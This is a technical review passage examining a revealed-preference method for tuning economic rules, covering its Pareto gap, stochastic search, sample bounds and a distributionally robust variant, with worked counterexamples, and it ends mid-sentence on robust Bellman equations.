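Here $v_i$ is the value the firm places on moving data, σ² is background noise, and $\alpha_{ji}$ is how strongly firm j's signal interferes with firm i's. The last term is the firm's bill. The price per unit of power starts at φ⁰ and rises at rate φ¹ with the total power in use. The regulator chooses φ = (φ⁰, φ¹).

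A firm that raises its transmission power improves its own signal and worsens everyone else's. It has no reason to care about the harm to others, so without a price the firms may well transmit at too high a power. A price that rises with congestion can correct this, but the right price depends on the values $v_i$, which only the firms know.

For each φ, the firms settle into an equilibrium μ(φ), a mixed strategy for every firm. The regulator looks for a φ at which this equilibrium also maximises total utility:

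$$\sum_i f^i_\phi(\mu(\phi))=\max_{\mu}\sum_i f^i_\phi(\mu).$$

Because the same φ appears on both sides, the equation compares what the firms do with what they could do under the same prices. It does not compare different prices, so even a very bad price satisfies it if the firms could gain nothing by coordinating. However, if every player can opt out for a payoff that does not depend on the rules, nobody does worse in equilibrium than by opting out.

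Each game lasts only one round, but the regulator learns over many games. It tries a price, observes the play that follows, and moves the price in the direction that seems to improve the result, much as a reinforcement learning agent adjusts its policy after receiving rewards. In effect, it faces a decision process with a single state and a continuous action, φ. The reward is unusual because the regulator cannot observe total utility and has to infer from the firms' actions how far they are from the best total. Snow and Krishnamurthy call this inference inverse reinforcement learning, the usual name for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour.

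### What choices reveal about preferences

The inference builds on a 1967 result by the economist Sydney Afriat, who showed how to test whether a series of choices could come from one stable preference. Suppose a firm divides its power between two channels and always prefers more power to less. Under limit 1, each unit of power on channel 1 uses one unit of the firm's allowance, and each unit on channel 2 uses half a unit. Limit 2 reverses these rates. The allowance is 1 under both limits.

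| Firm's choice | Power on channel 1 | Power on channel 2 | Allowance used under limit 1 | Allowance used under limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under limit 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Under limit 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1 |

Under limit 1, the firm could have made the choice it made under limit 2 and had 0.35 of the allowance left over, so it must prefer its limit 1 choice. Under limit 2, it could have repeated its limit 1 choice with 0.2 left over but didn't, which implies the opposite preference, so no single utility function that rises with power can explain both decisions.

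Afriat's test expresses this with inequalities. Let $g_t(x)$ be the amount by which a choice x exceeds limit t, which is negative if the choice leaves some allowance unused. The choices $x_1,\dots,x_T$ fit a stable preference exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ with

$$u_s-u_t-\lambda_t\,g_t(x_s)\le 0\qquad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of choice t, and $\lambda_t$ is the value of slightly relaxing limit t. In the example, the inequalities require $u_2\le u_1-0.35\lambda_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-0.2\lambda_2$, which cannot both be true.

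Snow and Krishnamurthy extend the test to groups and to mixed strategies. The designer holds φ fixed and imposes T different limits, called probes, on each of the n players in turn. For a mixed strategy, they replace $g_t(x_s)$ with the average of $g_t$ over the player's actions. They prove that the inequalities have a solution for every player exactly when there are increasing, concave utilities under which the observed play maximises the group's total utility.

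### The Pareto gap

Play will often fail this test, and the designer then needs to know by how much. The Pareto gap L(φ) is the smallest number r ≥ 0 for which some $u^i_t$ and positive $\lambda^i_t$ satisfy

$$u^i_s-u^i_t-\lambda^i_t\,g^i_t(\mu_s)\le \lambda^i_t\,r\qquad\text{for all players } i \text{ and probes } s,t.$$

Adding r to every $g_t$ makes each alternative appear to use r more of the allowance. In the two-channel example, any r above 0.2 removes the contradiction, because the firm's first choice then no longer appears to fit within limit 2. The gap is therefore 0.2, which means that the firm's choices become consistent if we ignore alternatives that would have saved it less than a fifth of its allowance. Economists use similar relaxations to measure how close a consumer is to being rational, and Snow and Krishnamurthy show that the gap is equivalent to one of them.

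The paper describes the calculation as a linear program, but the term $\lambda_t r$ multiplies two unknowns, so the problem is strictly linear only once $r$ is fixed. This causes little trouble in practice, since the designer can try a value of $r$, check whether the inequalities have a solution, and halve the remaining range.

### Why a gap of zero proves less than it seems to

A gap of zero means that some utilities would make the observed play optimal. These may differ from the players' real utilities. In the utilities constructed in the theorem's proof, each player's utility depends only on its own actions, so they leave out interference between firms, which is the reason for regulating them.

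The choice of probes weakens the test further. Suppose each probe caps a firm's total power at some level $C_t$, however the firm divides it among channels, and let $m_t$ be the firm's average power under that cap. Then $g_t(\mu_s)=m_s-C_t$. Taking s = t in the inequalities gives $C_t-m_t\le r$, so the gap is at least as large as the power any firm leaves unused. That is also enough, because with $u_t=m_t$ and every $\lambda_t=1$ all the other inequalities hold too. So for caps on total power,

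$$L(\phi)=\max_{i,t}\left(C^i_t-m^i_t\right).$$

The gap is the largest unused allowance. It does not depend on which channels the firms use or how much they interfere with one another.

This example is typical of the probes that the theorem allows. The theorem's proof requires each player's limits to be copies of a single limit, shifted in a fixed direction, so the limits never cross. If a player always uses its full allowance, its choice under the looser of two limits never fits within the tighter one. The contradiction in the table therefore cannot arise, and the player always passes.

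As a result, firms that all transmit at full permitted power and drown out one another's signals have a gap of zero, although the regulator wants to prevent this outcome. Firms that hold back to spare one another have a positive gap, even if holding back maximises their true total utility. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that more is always better, but with interference, total utility can fall as one firm's power rises. Probes with crossing limits, like those in the two-channel example, could detect more inconsistencies, but the theorem for groups does not cover them.

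### From strategies to samples

So far the designer has known each mixed strategy in full. With a partial specification it sees only N sampled actions under each probe, and replaces the true average of $g_t$ by the average over the sample:

$$g^i_t(\hat\mu_s)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}g^i_t(\gamma^{k}_s),$$

where $\gamma^k_s$ is the k-th observed joint action under probe s. Solving the same inequalities with these averages gives the sampled gap $\hat L(\phi)$. Snow and Krishnamurthy also require every $\lambda_t$ to exceed a small positive constant. One evaluation of the sampled gap takes T × N rounds of play, so the designer has good reason to evaluate it as seldom as possible.

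### A search with two evaluations per step

The designer has no formula for the gap as a function of φ and so cannot calculate its slope. Estimating the slope by moving each parameter up and down a little and comparing the results takes 14 evaluations per step for seven parameters. James Spall's simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation takes two evaluations per step for any number of parameters. *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (Maryak and Chin, 2004) illustrates the benefit of needing fewer evaluations with the timing of a city's traffic lights, where a single evaluation might require a large team with stopwatches on the streets.

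At step k, the search works as follows:

1. The designer draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each parameter. Together the signs form a vector Δ.
2. It evaluates the sampled gap at φ + cΔ and at φ − cΔ, where c is a small number.
3. It estimates the slope in parameter i as $\big[\hat L(\phi+c\Delta)-\hat L(\phi-c\Delta)\big]/(2c\Delta_i)$.
4. It moves φ against the estimated slope by a step proportional to 1/k and adds a random normal disturbance.
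5. If φ has left the permitted region, the designer moves it to the nearest permitted point.

Every parameter has its own slope estimate, although only two evaluations were made, and any single estimate is poor. For small c, the estimate for parameter i is approximately

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_i}+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\Delta_j}{\Delta_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi_j}.$$

The second term is an error, but it averages to zero because the signs are independent. If the true slopes are 3 and 1, for example, equal signs give the estimates 4 and 4, and opposite signs give 2 and −2. Both pairs are far from the true slopes, but their average is exactly 3 and 1. Because each step is small, the errors largely cancel over many steps.

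Step 4 adds a random disturbance because the gap may have several local minima. A search that only moves downhill stops at the first minimum it reaches, but the disturbance can move it out again. The disturbance shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$, more slowly than the step size, so the search can keep escaping local minima for a long time before it settles. But Maryak and Chin estimate that after 100,000 iterations, a search with added noise has an error about 30 times as large as one without.

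They also prove that, under additional conditions, the search can reach the global minimum without added noise, because the errors in the slope estimates already act as noise. In their test on a five-parameter function with many local minima, this simpler version found the global minimum within 1,000 evaluations in five out of ten runs, while a genetic algorithm never found it.

### The convergence theorem and its kinks

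Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that the search converges in probability to the set of φ with the smallest possible gap. In other words, for any distance, the probability that φ is farther than this from the set goes to zero as both the number of steps and the number of samples N go to infinity. N must grow because, with a fixed N, the search minimises the average sampled gap, which may have its minimum somewhere else. (For a fixed N, they replace the sampled gap with a distributionally robust loss.)

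They conclude from the theorem that if the search ends at zero, the designer has found rules consistent with the social optimum, and if it ends at a positive gap, no such rules exist. The second claim is true only in the limit. After any finite number of steps, a positive gap may mean either that no such rules exist or that the search has not found them yet, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence to help distinguish the two cases.

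The proof also depends on L(φ) being smooth, which is not true in general. It relies on Maryak and Chin's theorem for searches with added noise, which requires a smooth function, and Snow and Krishnamurthy state that L(φ) has three continuous derivatives. Suppose two firms have caps on total power, and raising φ shifts costs from one firm to the other, so that one leaves φ of its allowance unused and the other 1 − φ. The gap L(φ) is the larger of these two numbers. It falls with slope −1 until φ = 0.5 and then rises with slope 1, so it has a kink at its minimum, which is the point the search is meant to find.

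The claim of smoothness relies on Freund's 1985 formula for the derivatives of a linear program's optimal value. These derivatives may not exist when the program or its dual has more than one solution, which is why De Wolf (2018) extends the formula in *Generalized Derivatives of the Optimal Value of a Linear Program*. The proof also needs the players' behaviour to vary smoothly with φ, but a small change in the rules can move a group from one equilibrium to another, so that the observed play changes abruptly.

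The search may still work. In the two-firm example, it would move towards 0.5 from either side and settle there as its steps shrink. Snow and Krishnamurthy remark that differentiability may not be necessary. However, their proof covers fewer games than they suggest, and newer work has not removed the problem. *Global Convergence and Acceleration for Single Observation Gradient Free Optimization* (2025) still lists a gradient without jumps among the standard assumptions for the two-evaluation search.

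### How many samples the gap needs

With finitely many samples, the designer wants to know how far the true gap can lie above the observed one. The answer takes a few lines. Suppose every sampled average is within ε of its true value, and take the $u_t$ and $\lambda_t$ that solve the sampled inequalities with $r=\hat L(\phi)$. Then

$$u^i_s-u^i_t\;\le\;\lambda^i_t\left(g^i_t(\hat\mu_s)+\hat L(\phi)\right)\;\le\;\lambda^i_t\left(g^i_t(\mu_s)+\hat L(\phi)+\varepsilon\right).$$

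The same numbers therefore solve the true inequalities with $r=\hat L(\phi)+\varepsilon$, and the true gap cannot be larger than that. There are nT² averages, one for each player and each pair of probes. If the values of g lie in a range of width G, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that any one average is off by more than ε to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2N/G^2}$, and the union bound gives

$$\Pr\left[L(\phi)\le\hat L(\phi)+\varepsilon\right]\;\ge\;1-2nT^2e^{-2\varepsilon^2N/G^2}.$$

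For three players, ten probes, G = 1 and ε = 0.1, the designer needs N = 470 samples under each probe for 95% confidence, or 4,700 rounds of play. Halving ε raises N to 1,879, about four times as many. N depends much less on the number of probes. With 100 probes, N rises only to 700, but the total rises to 70,000 rounds.

Snow and Krishnamurthy publish a slightly different bound. They write c for the expected value of the sampled gap and state that L(φ) ≤ c + ε with probability at least

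$$\left(1-2e^{-2\varepsilon^2N/G^2}\right)^{nT^2}.$$

This is awkward to use, since the designer observes the sampled gap and not its expected value. It is also hard to interpret, because L(φ) and c are both fixed numbers and comparing them involves no chance. Multiplying the probabilities also treats the averages as independent, but each set of N samples is used in T of them, one for each limit. The union bound doesn't require independence and gives almost the same probability here. At N = 470 it gives 95.0%, and the product gives 95.2%.

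Snow and Krishnamurthy calculate the width G by assuming that players never exceed their limit, so that g is never positive. But the test also checks actions taken under a loose limit against a tighter one, which they may well exceed. Suppose g measures the excess as a share of the limit, and the limits are 1 and 3. An action of 3 exceeds the tighter limit by 200%, so g ranges from −1 to 2 and G is 3 instead of 1. The required N is then nine times as large, about 4,200.

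All of these figures apply to a single φ chosen before the samples arrive. The search instead uses the samples to choose φ and favours values whose observed gap happened to be small, so the smallest observed gap is too optimistic (the winner's curse). The simplest remedy is to fix φ when the search ends and then collect a fresh set of samples. If the designer wants the bound to hold at all 2,000 evaluations of a 1,000-step search, with new samples each time, N rises from 470 to 850. Even at 470, the search would use 9.4 million rounds of play. Because the bound always adds ε, the designer cannot certify a gap of exactly zero from any finite sample.

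### The search in two simulated games

Snow and Krishnamurthy tested the search in two simulated games. In the spectrum game, four firms chose among 25 power levels. The simulation drew the values $v_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, restricted to positive numbers. It drew the interference strengths uniformly from 0 to 0.3. With ten probes and 1,000 steps, the Pareto gap fell steadily while the firms' total utility rose.

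It is encouraging that the gap and total utility moved together, but lower prices alone could explain this. Each firm's action is a single number and the probes are shifted copies of one limit, so the gap is at least as large as the permitted power that firms leave unused, measured on the scale of g. Lower prices generally lead firms to use more power, which reduces the gap. They also raise total utility unless the added interference outweighs the savings, because total utility subtracts payments to the regulator without counting them as a gain to anyone. A regulator could therefore improve both measures by cutting prices, without making firms account for the harm they do to one another. A more direct test would compare the firms' total utility with the highest total they could reach at the same prices, which can be calculated from the information in the simulation.

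The second game has three firms along a river. Firm i produces an amount $x_i$, pollutes in proportion to it, and earns

$$f^i(x)=(d_1-c_{1i})\,x_i-c_{2i}\,x_i^2-d_2\,x_i\sqrt{X},$$

where X is the total output of the three firms. Two monitoring stations limit total pollution. The designer, a local authority, sets seven parameters between 0 and 1: $d_2$, which determines how quickly the market price falls as output grows, and two cost parameters for each firm. The probes change how much pollution each unit of output causes. In each of 200 runs from random starting points, the gap reached zero in fewer than 30 steps, which means at most 60 evaluations. The theorem promises nothing about speed, so this is a much better result than it guarantees.

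The firms' gains are less clear, because the experiment measured the gap and not their profits. The two pollution limits apply to all firms jointly, whereas the revealed-preference theorem assumes a separate limit for each player, so the theorem does not establish what a zero gap means in this game. The designer can remove most of the conflict between firms by setting $d_2$ close to zero, because one firm's output affects another's profit only through $d_2$, apart from the shared pollution limits. In one run of an earlier version of the experiment, with a somewhat different profit function, the search reached a gap of zero after 59 steps and had lowered $d_2$ from 0.198 to 0.018. Real authorities can tax pollution, but they can rarely choose how the market price responds to output.

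Neither experiment tests what happens with few samples. In the spectrum game, the search received the firms' full mixed strategies. In the river game, the software computes equilibria in which each firm chooses one output with certainty, so a single observation reveals its whole strategy.

### Players who are still learning, and players who look ahead

The method assumes that the players are in a Nash equilibrium each time the designer observes them. Snow and Krishnamurthy say that this is a convention of mechanism design and that their results do not depend on it. The players may reach their joint strategy by any learning process that ends in a fixed strategy for each setting of the rules. In their spectrum simulation, for example, firms are more likely to choose better actions but do not always choose the best one, as in quantal response equilibrium, a model of imperfect players.

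The reply is right about the calculation, since the inequalities use only observed actions. But a fixed strategy is still a strong assumption. If firms are still adjusting while the designer collects its 470 samples, the samples come from different strategies and depend on one another, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies. The same rules must also lead to the same play every time, which is not guaranteed in a game with several equilibria. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of spectrum auctions in Canada, makes weaker assumptions about behaviour. It reports that a behavioural model with minimal assumptions reliably predicted the outcomes of alternative auction rules.

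A more serious difficulty is that players may anticipate how the designer will react. The search changes the rules in response to their play, so a far-sighted player has an incentive to influence it. For example, if the regulator cuts prices when power goes unused, a firm can transmit less for a while and pay the lower price afterwards. Four large firms would probably notice the pattern over a thousand price changes.

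Snow and Krishnamurthy rule this out by treating the games as independent, so that each player cares only about the current round. They note that research on repeated auctions with short-sighted buyers makes the same assumption. They also acknowledge that if players did plan ahead, the gap would depend on the whole history of rules and play instead of on φ alone. The search's target would then keep changing, a case that their theorem does not cover and that they leave to future work. The assumption is easier to accept when there are many small players, none of whom can noticeably affect the next change in the rules.

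## Making the rule-tuning procedure distributionally robust

If the designer observes only N actions under each probe, the rules with the smallest sampled Pareto gap may not have the smallest true gap. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore replace the sampled gap with its worst-case expected value over a Wasserstein ball around the sampled play. The stochastic search over the rules φ is otherwise unchanged.

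### The robust Pareto gap

Let z be a table of play with one action $x^i_s$ for each player i under each probe s. The designer has N such tables, $z_1,\dots,z_N$. Let ψ stand for all the utility numbers $u^i_t$ and $\lambda^i_t$ in the Pareto gap inequalities. Dividing each inequality by $\lambda^i_t$ gives the smallest r ≥ 0 that satisfies all of them for a single table:

$$h(\psi,z)=\max\left\{0,\;\max_{i,s,t}\left[\frac{u^i_s-u^i_t}{\lambda^i_t}-g^i_t(x^i_s)\right]\right\}.$$

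The robust gap is the worst expected value of this loss, for the best choice of ψ:

$$\hat L_\rho(\phi)=\min_{\psi}\;\max_{q\,\in\,\mathcal U_\rho(\hat p_N)}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\left[h(\psi,z)\right].$$

In the simplest case, one firm faces one cap on its power. There are no utilities to compare, so h is the power the firm leaves unused. If it leaves 0.1 unused on average, the sampled gap is 0.1. Nature can lower the firm's power by ρ on average, so the robust gap is 0.1 + ρ, as long as the firm has that much power to lose.

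Another difference is that the sampled gap averages the constraint values over all the samples before finding r, while the robust gap finds r for each table and then averages.

### What a small robust gap guarantees

Snow and Krishnamurthy state that if the true play lies in the ball, a robust gap of at most c implies a true gap of at most c. Their printed proof treats only c = 0, but the general case follows from Jensen's inequality. Let p be the true distribution of tables and ψ* the choice of ψ that attains the robust gap. Then

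$$c\;\ge\;\mathbb E_p\left[h(\psi^*,z)\right]\;\ge\;\max\left\{0,\;\max_{i,s,t}\left[\frac{u^i_s-u^i_t}{\lambda^i_t}-\mathbb E_p\, g^i_t(x^i_s)\right]\right\}\;\ge\;L(\phi).$$

The first inequality holds because p is in the ball. The second holds because h is a maximum of affine functions of the constraint values, and the average of a maximum is never below the maximum of the averages. The third holds because the numbers in ψ* satisfy the true inequalities with r equal to the middle expression, and the true gap is the smallest r for which such numbers exist.

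Only the general case matters, because the robust gap is never zero when the radius is positive. Setting s = t in the definition gives $h\ge -g^i_t(x^i_t)$, where the right-hand side is the allowance that player i leaves unused under probe t. Nature may choose any permitted actions, so it can always make some player use slightly less than the limit, which makes h positive.

The guarantee holds for every ψ at once, so fitting the utilities to the samples does not invalidate it. But like the concentration bound in the previous section, it applies to only one φ at a time, so the designer still has to collect fresh samples for the final rules or account for the chance of failure at each evaluation.

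### Does the search find the best rules?

Snow and Krishnamurthy also make the stronger claim that, with the robust gap, the search converges to the minimisers of the true gap as the number of steps grows, even if N stays fixed. They do not include a proof. The claim would follow if the robust gap reached zero, because the true gap would then also be zero, which is its minimum. But the robust gap cannot reach zero when the radius is positive, so the search minimises an upper bound on the true gap, and the rules that minimise this bound may not minimise the true gap.

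Two firms with one cap each are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the designer knows their play perfectly, and the firms choose independently under rule 2.

| Rule | Power each firm leaves unused | True gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + ρ |
| 2 | 0 or 0.16, with equal probability | 0.08 | 0.12 + ρ |

Under rule 2, each firm leaves 0.08 unused on average, which is the true gap. But in three quarters of the rounds at least one firm leaves 0.16 unused, so the larger of the two firms' unused amounts has an expected value of 0.12. The robust search therefore selects rule 1 at any small radius, including zero, and more samples do not change this.

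The convergence theorem's assumptions exclude firms that leave power unused. But if those assumptions hold and the probes are shifted copies of one limit, the true gap is zero under every rule, so there is no better rule to find. The interesting cases are those like the spectrum game, where the price makes firms leave power unused.

When the limits cross, the robust gap can stay well above zero even if the true gap is zero and the designer has perfect knowledge. The firm with two channels from the previous section is an example. Under limit 1, it is equally likely to use a power of 1 on channel 1 or a power of 2 on channel 2. Under limit 2, it is equally likely to use 2 on channel 1 or 1 on channel 2. Each choice uses the full allowance. On average, its play under either limit would exceed the other limit by 0.25, so the averages contain no contradiction and the true gap is zero. However,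 half of the choices under each limit would leave half the allowance unused under the other. Whatever utilities the designer tries, at least one of the two comparisons requires an r of 0.5 or more half the time, so the robust gap is at least 0.25, even at ρ = 0.

A weaker claim does hold. Let φ̂ minimise the robust gap and φ* minimise the true gap. If the true play under φ̂ lies in its ball, then

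$$L(\hat\phi)\;\le\;\hat L_\rho(\hat\phi)\;\le\;\hat L_\rho(\phi^*).$$

The chosen rules are thus worse than the best ones by at most the robust gap minus the true gap, both evaluated at φ*. In the two-rule example, this bound is 0.04 + ρ, and the actual loss is 0.02.

### The missing radius

All of this assumes that the true distribution of play lies in the ball. Snow and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the designer cannot know this, and leave calculating a radius to future work. The concentration inequalities of Fournier and Guillin could supply one, but the ball contains distributions over whole tables of play, and a table's dimension is the dimension of an action times the number of players times the number of probes. In the test of the robust algorithm, this is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30.

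*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the general rate of $N^{-1/d}$ is exact for d-dimensional distributions. At this rate, halving the radius in 30 dimensions takes $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as many samples. Ignoring constants, 401 samples give a radius of 0.82, and a radius of 0.1 would need $10^{30}$ samples.

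The direct concentration bound from the previous section limits the error in the gap to 0.1 with 95% confidence, using the same 401 samples, if the constraint values lie in a range of width 1. Using four times as many samples halves this limit. The direct bound is much better because it concerns only 75 averages of single numbers, one for each player and pair of probes.

The Wasserstein rate is better in some special cases, and two of them apply here. *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance* (Dedecker, Fischer and Michel, 2026) extends Fournier and Guillin's inequalities so that the rate depends on the dimension of the region where the outcomes fall, measured by how many small balls cover it, rather than the dimension of the surrounding space. If all players use their full allowance under straight-line limits, each two-part action lies on a line and the dimension falls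 from 30 to 15. Halving the radius then takes about 33,000 times as many samples, which is still far too many.

Independence between probes helps much more. The formula for the robust gap in Snow and Krishnamurthy centres the ball on the product of the empirical distributions for the separate probes, which combines every observation under one probe with every observation under the others. The Wasserstein distance between two such products is at most the sum of the distances for the separate probes. Each of those involves only six dimensions, so halving the radius now takes 64 times as many samples. If the designer also combines the players' actions separately, which is valid when they randomise independently, the dimension falls to two and halving the radius takes about four times as many samples.

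These products are enormous. With 100 samples for each of five probes, the first has ten billion tables. The algorithm avoids this by combining the first observation from every probe into one table, the second observation from every probe into another, and so on, which gives only N tables. The 30-dimensional rate applies to this smaller collection.

A simpler remedy is to average before looking for r, as the sampled gap does. The worst case then applies to each inequality separately, replacing the sampled average of $g^i_t$ with its lowest value in the ball. For a linear limit, this lowers the average by at most ρ times the limit's steepness. The result is the original inequalities plus a fixed margin, which is essentially the direct bound again. This version avoids the excess that Jensen's inequality creates and needs no new algorithm. However, a margin that is the same under all rules certifies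 the final result without changing which rules look best.

A designer who fears that play will change later can choose a fixed radius for other reasons. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Inverse Multiobjective Optimization* (Dong and Zeng, 2020) proves a guarantee for a fixed radius in a related problem, where a learner infers what decision-makers want from noisy observations of their choices. Over a ball of the same radius around the true distribution, the estimate's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest achievable worst-case loss by at most an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. The rate does not depend on the dimension because the guarantee compares two robust solutions and does not require the ball around the empirical distribution to contain the true one.

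### Solving for the worst case

The Wasserstein dual turns the robust gap into a minimisation with infinitely many constraints:

$$\min_{\psi,\;w\ge0,\;v}\;\rho w+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N v_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(\psi,z)-w\,\|z-z_j\|\le v_j\ \text{ for every } j \text{ and every table } z.$$

Here w is the price of moving a table by one unit and $v_j$ is the worst loss, net of that price, that nature can reach from the j-th observed table. The equivalence comes from *Decomposition Algorithm for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric* (2017), which also shows that a modified exchange method reaches any desired accuracy in finitely many steps. Snow and Krishnamurthy use an exchange method of this kind:

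1. The designer starts with an empty list of constraints for each observed table and with arbitrary values of ψ, w and v.
2. For each observed table $z_j$, it searches for the table z that violates its constraint the most.
3. If the violation is positive, it adds the constraint for this z to the list.
4. It solves the finite program that contains only the listed constraints, which gives new values of ψ, w and v.
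5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until no violation exceeds a tolerance η.

The search in step 2 covers all 30 coordinates of z, but it can be split into small problems. Each term inside h depends on one player's action under one probe, so changing a single action in a table is enough to reach the worst case. With three players and five probes, the designer can solve 75 problems with two unknowns each and take the worst result. Straight-line limits make these problems concave, so a solver can find the true maximum, but curved limits can create false maxima.

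The finite program is not convex, because it divides differences in u by λ, so a solver may return poor utilities. The bound is then looser but still valid, since the guarantee holds for any ψ. But if the solver misses the worst table, it can return a robust gap that is too low.

The tolerance η also affects the guarantee, because some constraints may still be violated by up to η when the method stops. Raising every $v_j$ by η fixes these violations and adds η to the objective, so the designer should certify the final objective plus η. At η = 0.1, this adds as much to the gap as the sampling error of the direct bound with 401 samples.

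The printed algorithm instead ends by reporting the largest loss over all tables within a total distance ρ of the observed actions. This can be lower than the worst expected loss over the Wasserstein ball, because the ball also contains distributions that move a small share of the probability much farther than ρ.

### Eight iterations instead of 10³³

Snow and Krishnamurthy bound the number of iterations, up to a constant factor, by

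$$\left(\frac1\eta+1\right)^{2Tn+2}.$$

With η = 0.1, five probes and three players, the bound is $11^{32}$, or about $10^{33}$. It comes from Dong and Zeng, who prove it with a packing argument. While the method runs, each new solution lies at least a certain distance from all earlier ones. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points this far apart, and that number grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

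The unknowns are the 2Tn utility numbers, the variable w and one $v_j$ for each sample, so the exponent should be 2Tn + N + 1. The printed exponent matches this only when N = 1. It is correct for an earlier version of the method, which uses a single noisy data set. With 100 samples, the corrected bound is about $10^{136}$, leaving out a constant that grows as the radius shrinks. These figures are a poor guide to actual running times, and Dong and Zeng remark that the method usually needs far fewer iterations.

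It needed about eight in Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations, which used a tolerance of 0.1 and radii of 0.001, 1 and 10. They averaged the results over 200 simulations for each radius. Three players each choose an action with two parts. Under each of five probes, a player has a total allowance of 1, and a unit of either part uses a randomly drawn amount of it, between 0.1 and 1.1.

This is good evidence that the computation is manageable, but the runs do not test whether robust rules do better on unseen play, because they contain no rules to tune and no sampling error to protect against. Each player's utility depends only on its own action and has a single best choice under each probe, so repeated samples are identical.

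The radii are also extreme. No permitted action is longer than 10, so at a radius of 10 nature can reduce one player's action to zero in every table. This makes the robust gap exactly 1, whatever the players did. A radius of 0.001 adds less than 0.002 to the gap, much less than the tolerance.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Multi-Agent Coordinated Sensing*, tested the accuracy of the earlier version of the method by estimating the utilities of three cooperating radars from signals with added noise. They measured the error as the distance between the best joint choices under the estimated utilities and those under the true ones. Over 100 simulations at a radius of 0.2, the robust estimate reduced the worst-case error from 0.90 to 0.46 but raised the average error from 0.063 to 0.069. This trade is attractive for someone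 worried about a single bad estimate. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, apply the same idea to groups of drones that a radar observes.

Both papers use the robust step to estimate utilities, not to choose rules. To test the rule-tuning method directly, one could run the search on, say, 20 samples per probe, once with the sampled gap and once with the robust gap, and compare the true gaps of the two resulting sets of rules. This would be easy in a simulation, which can compute the players' full mixed strategies.

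### Payments that keep reports honest

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a different design problem, in which the players report information and the ambiguity set shrinks as reports accumulate. For example, an employer pays several workers to label images. Looking at an image takes effort, and a worker can lie or report a label without looking. The employer does not know the correct labels, so it pays each worker based on whether the worker's report matches a colleague's.

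In the example, half the images show cats and half show tigers, each worker is right 90% of the time, and looking at an image costs 0.1. Two honest workers agree on 82% of the images. The cheapest scheme pays 5/32 for agreement and deducts 5/32 for disagreement. On average, an honest worker then gets exactly 0.1 and a worker who guesses gets zero.

If the workers are any less accurate than assumed, this scheme pays an honest worker too little to cover the effort. At 80% accuracy, for example, an honest worker averages only 0.056. A scheme that pays or deducts 1 works for any accuracy above about 66%, but it costs 0.64 per report when the workers are 90% accurate.

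The robust scheme lies between the two. The employer requires honesty to pay by a margin m under the estimated probabilities. If no payment or deduction exceeds κ, an error of θ in total variation changes a worker's expected pay by at most 2κθ, so the margin protects against every distribution within m/(2κ) of the estimate. With a margin of 0.05, for example, the employer can pay 0.26 for agreement and deduct 0.36 for disagreement. This scheme costs 0.15 per report and tolerates a total variation error of about 0.07. Honest work still pays if both workers' accuracy falls to 85%.

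The employer has to estimate these probabilities from the reports themselves, so robustness affects more than cost. If an estimate is wrong and the payments encourage lying, the lies corrupt the next estimate too. Han and colleagues therefore begin with a phase in which workers earn money for matching correct labels from an outside expert. After that, the employer works in periods that double in length. At the start of each, it re-estimates the probabilities, reduces the radius in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past rounds, and computes new payments with a smaller margin.

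With high probability, being honest is the best strategy for every worker in every round. The total overpayment, relative to what an employer who knew the probabilities from the start would pay, grows in proportion to the number of workers and the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues also prove that no scheme that keeps workers honest with high probability can achieve slower growth in the worst case.

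The simulation used three workers, three labels and a million rounds, and was repeated 1,000 times. Honest workers always earned at least 0.074 more per image than they would have by lying or guessing. However, the simulated workers were honest by design, and the check only calculated what they would have earned otherwise. The settings also relied on the true probabilities, which a real employer would not know. The phase with expert labels took up about a tenth of the rounds.

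Han and colleagues can calculate their radius because each of their sets describes one worker's label, which has only a few possible values. Adding a worker creates more of these small sets without increasing the dimension of the existing ones, whereas adding a player to a table of joint play increases the table's dimension. The employer in their model also starts out knowing each worker's utility, which is pay minus a known cost of effort, while the designer in the spectrum game knows nothing about the firms' utilities.

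Both methods assume that players care only about the current round. The margin can absorb occasional lies, since they shift the estimates only slightly. But workers who plan ahead could misreport systematically in one period to get higher payments in the next, and the guarantee does not cover this.

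## Carrying the worst case through many time steps

In most of the games so far, a round ends once everyone has moved, but in a decision process the environment responds to every action with a new state, so an error in the estimated probabilities is harmful at every step.

Suppose a process gives rewards until it ends. At each step the learner can take a risky action, which earns 1 and has an estimated 0.9 probability of letting the process continue, or a safe action, which earns 0.45 and never ends the process. The discount factor is 0.9. Always taking the risky action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.26, and always taking the safe one is worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5. The plug-in method therefore chooses the risky action.

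If the survival probability may be 0.1 lower, the risky action is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 3.57, and the robust policy chooses the safe action. Hoeffding's inequality gives a radius of 0.1 at 95% confidence after 185 uses of the risky action. The risky action is better as long as its survival probability is above 0.864. If the observed frequency stays at 0.9, the robust policy switches to the risky action after about 1,440 uses.

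### The robust Bellman equation

With two actions and one live state, it is easy to compare every policy. For larger processes, the learner solves an equation that links the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

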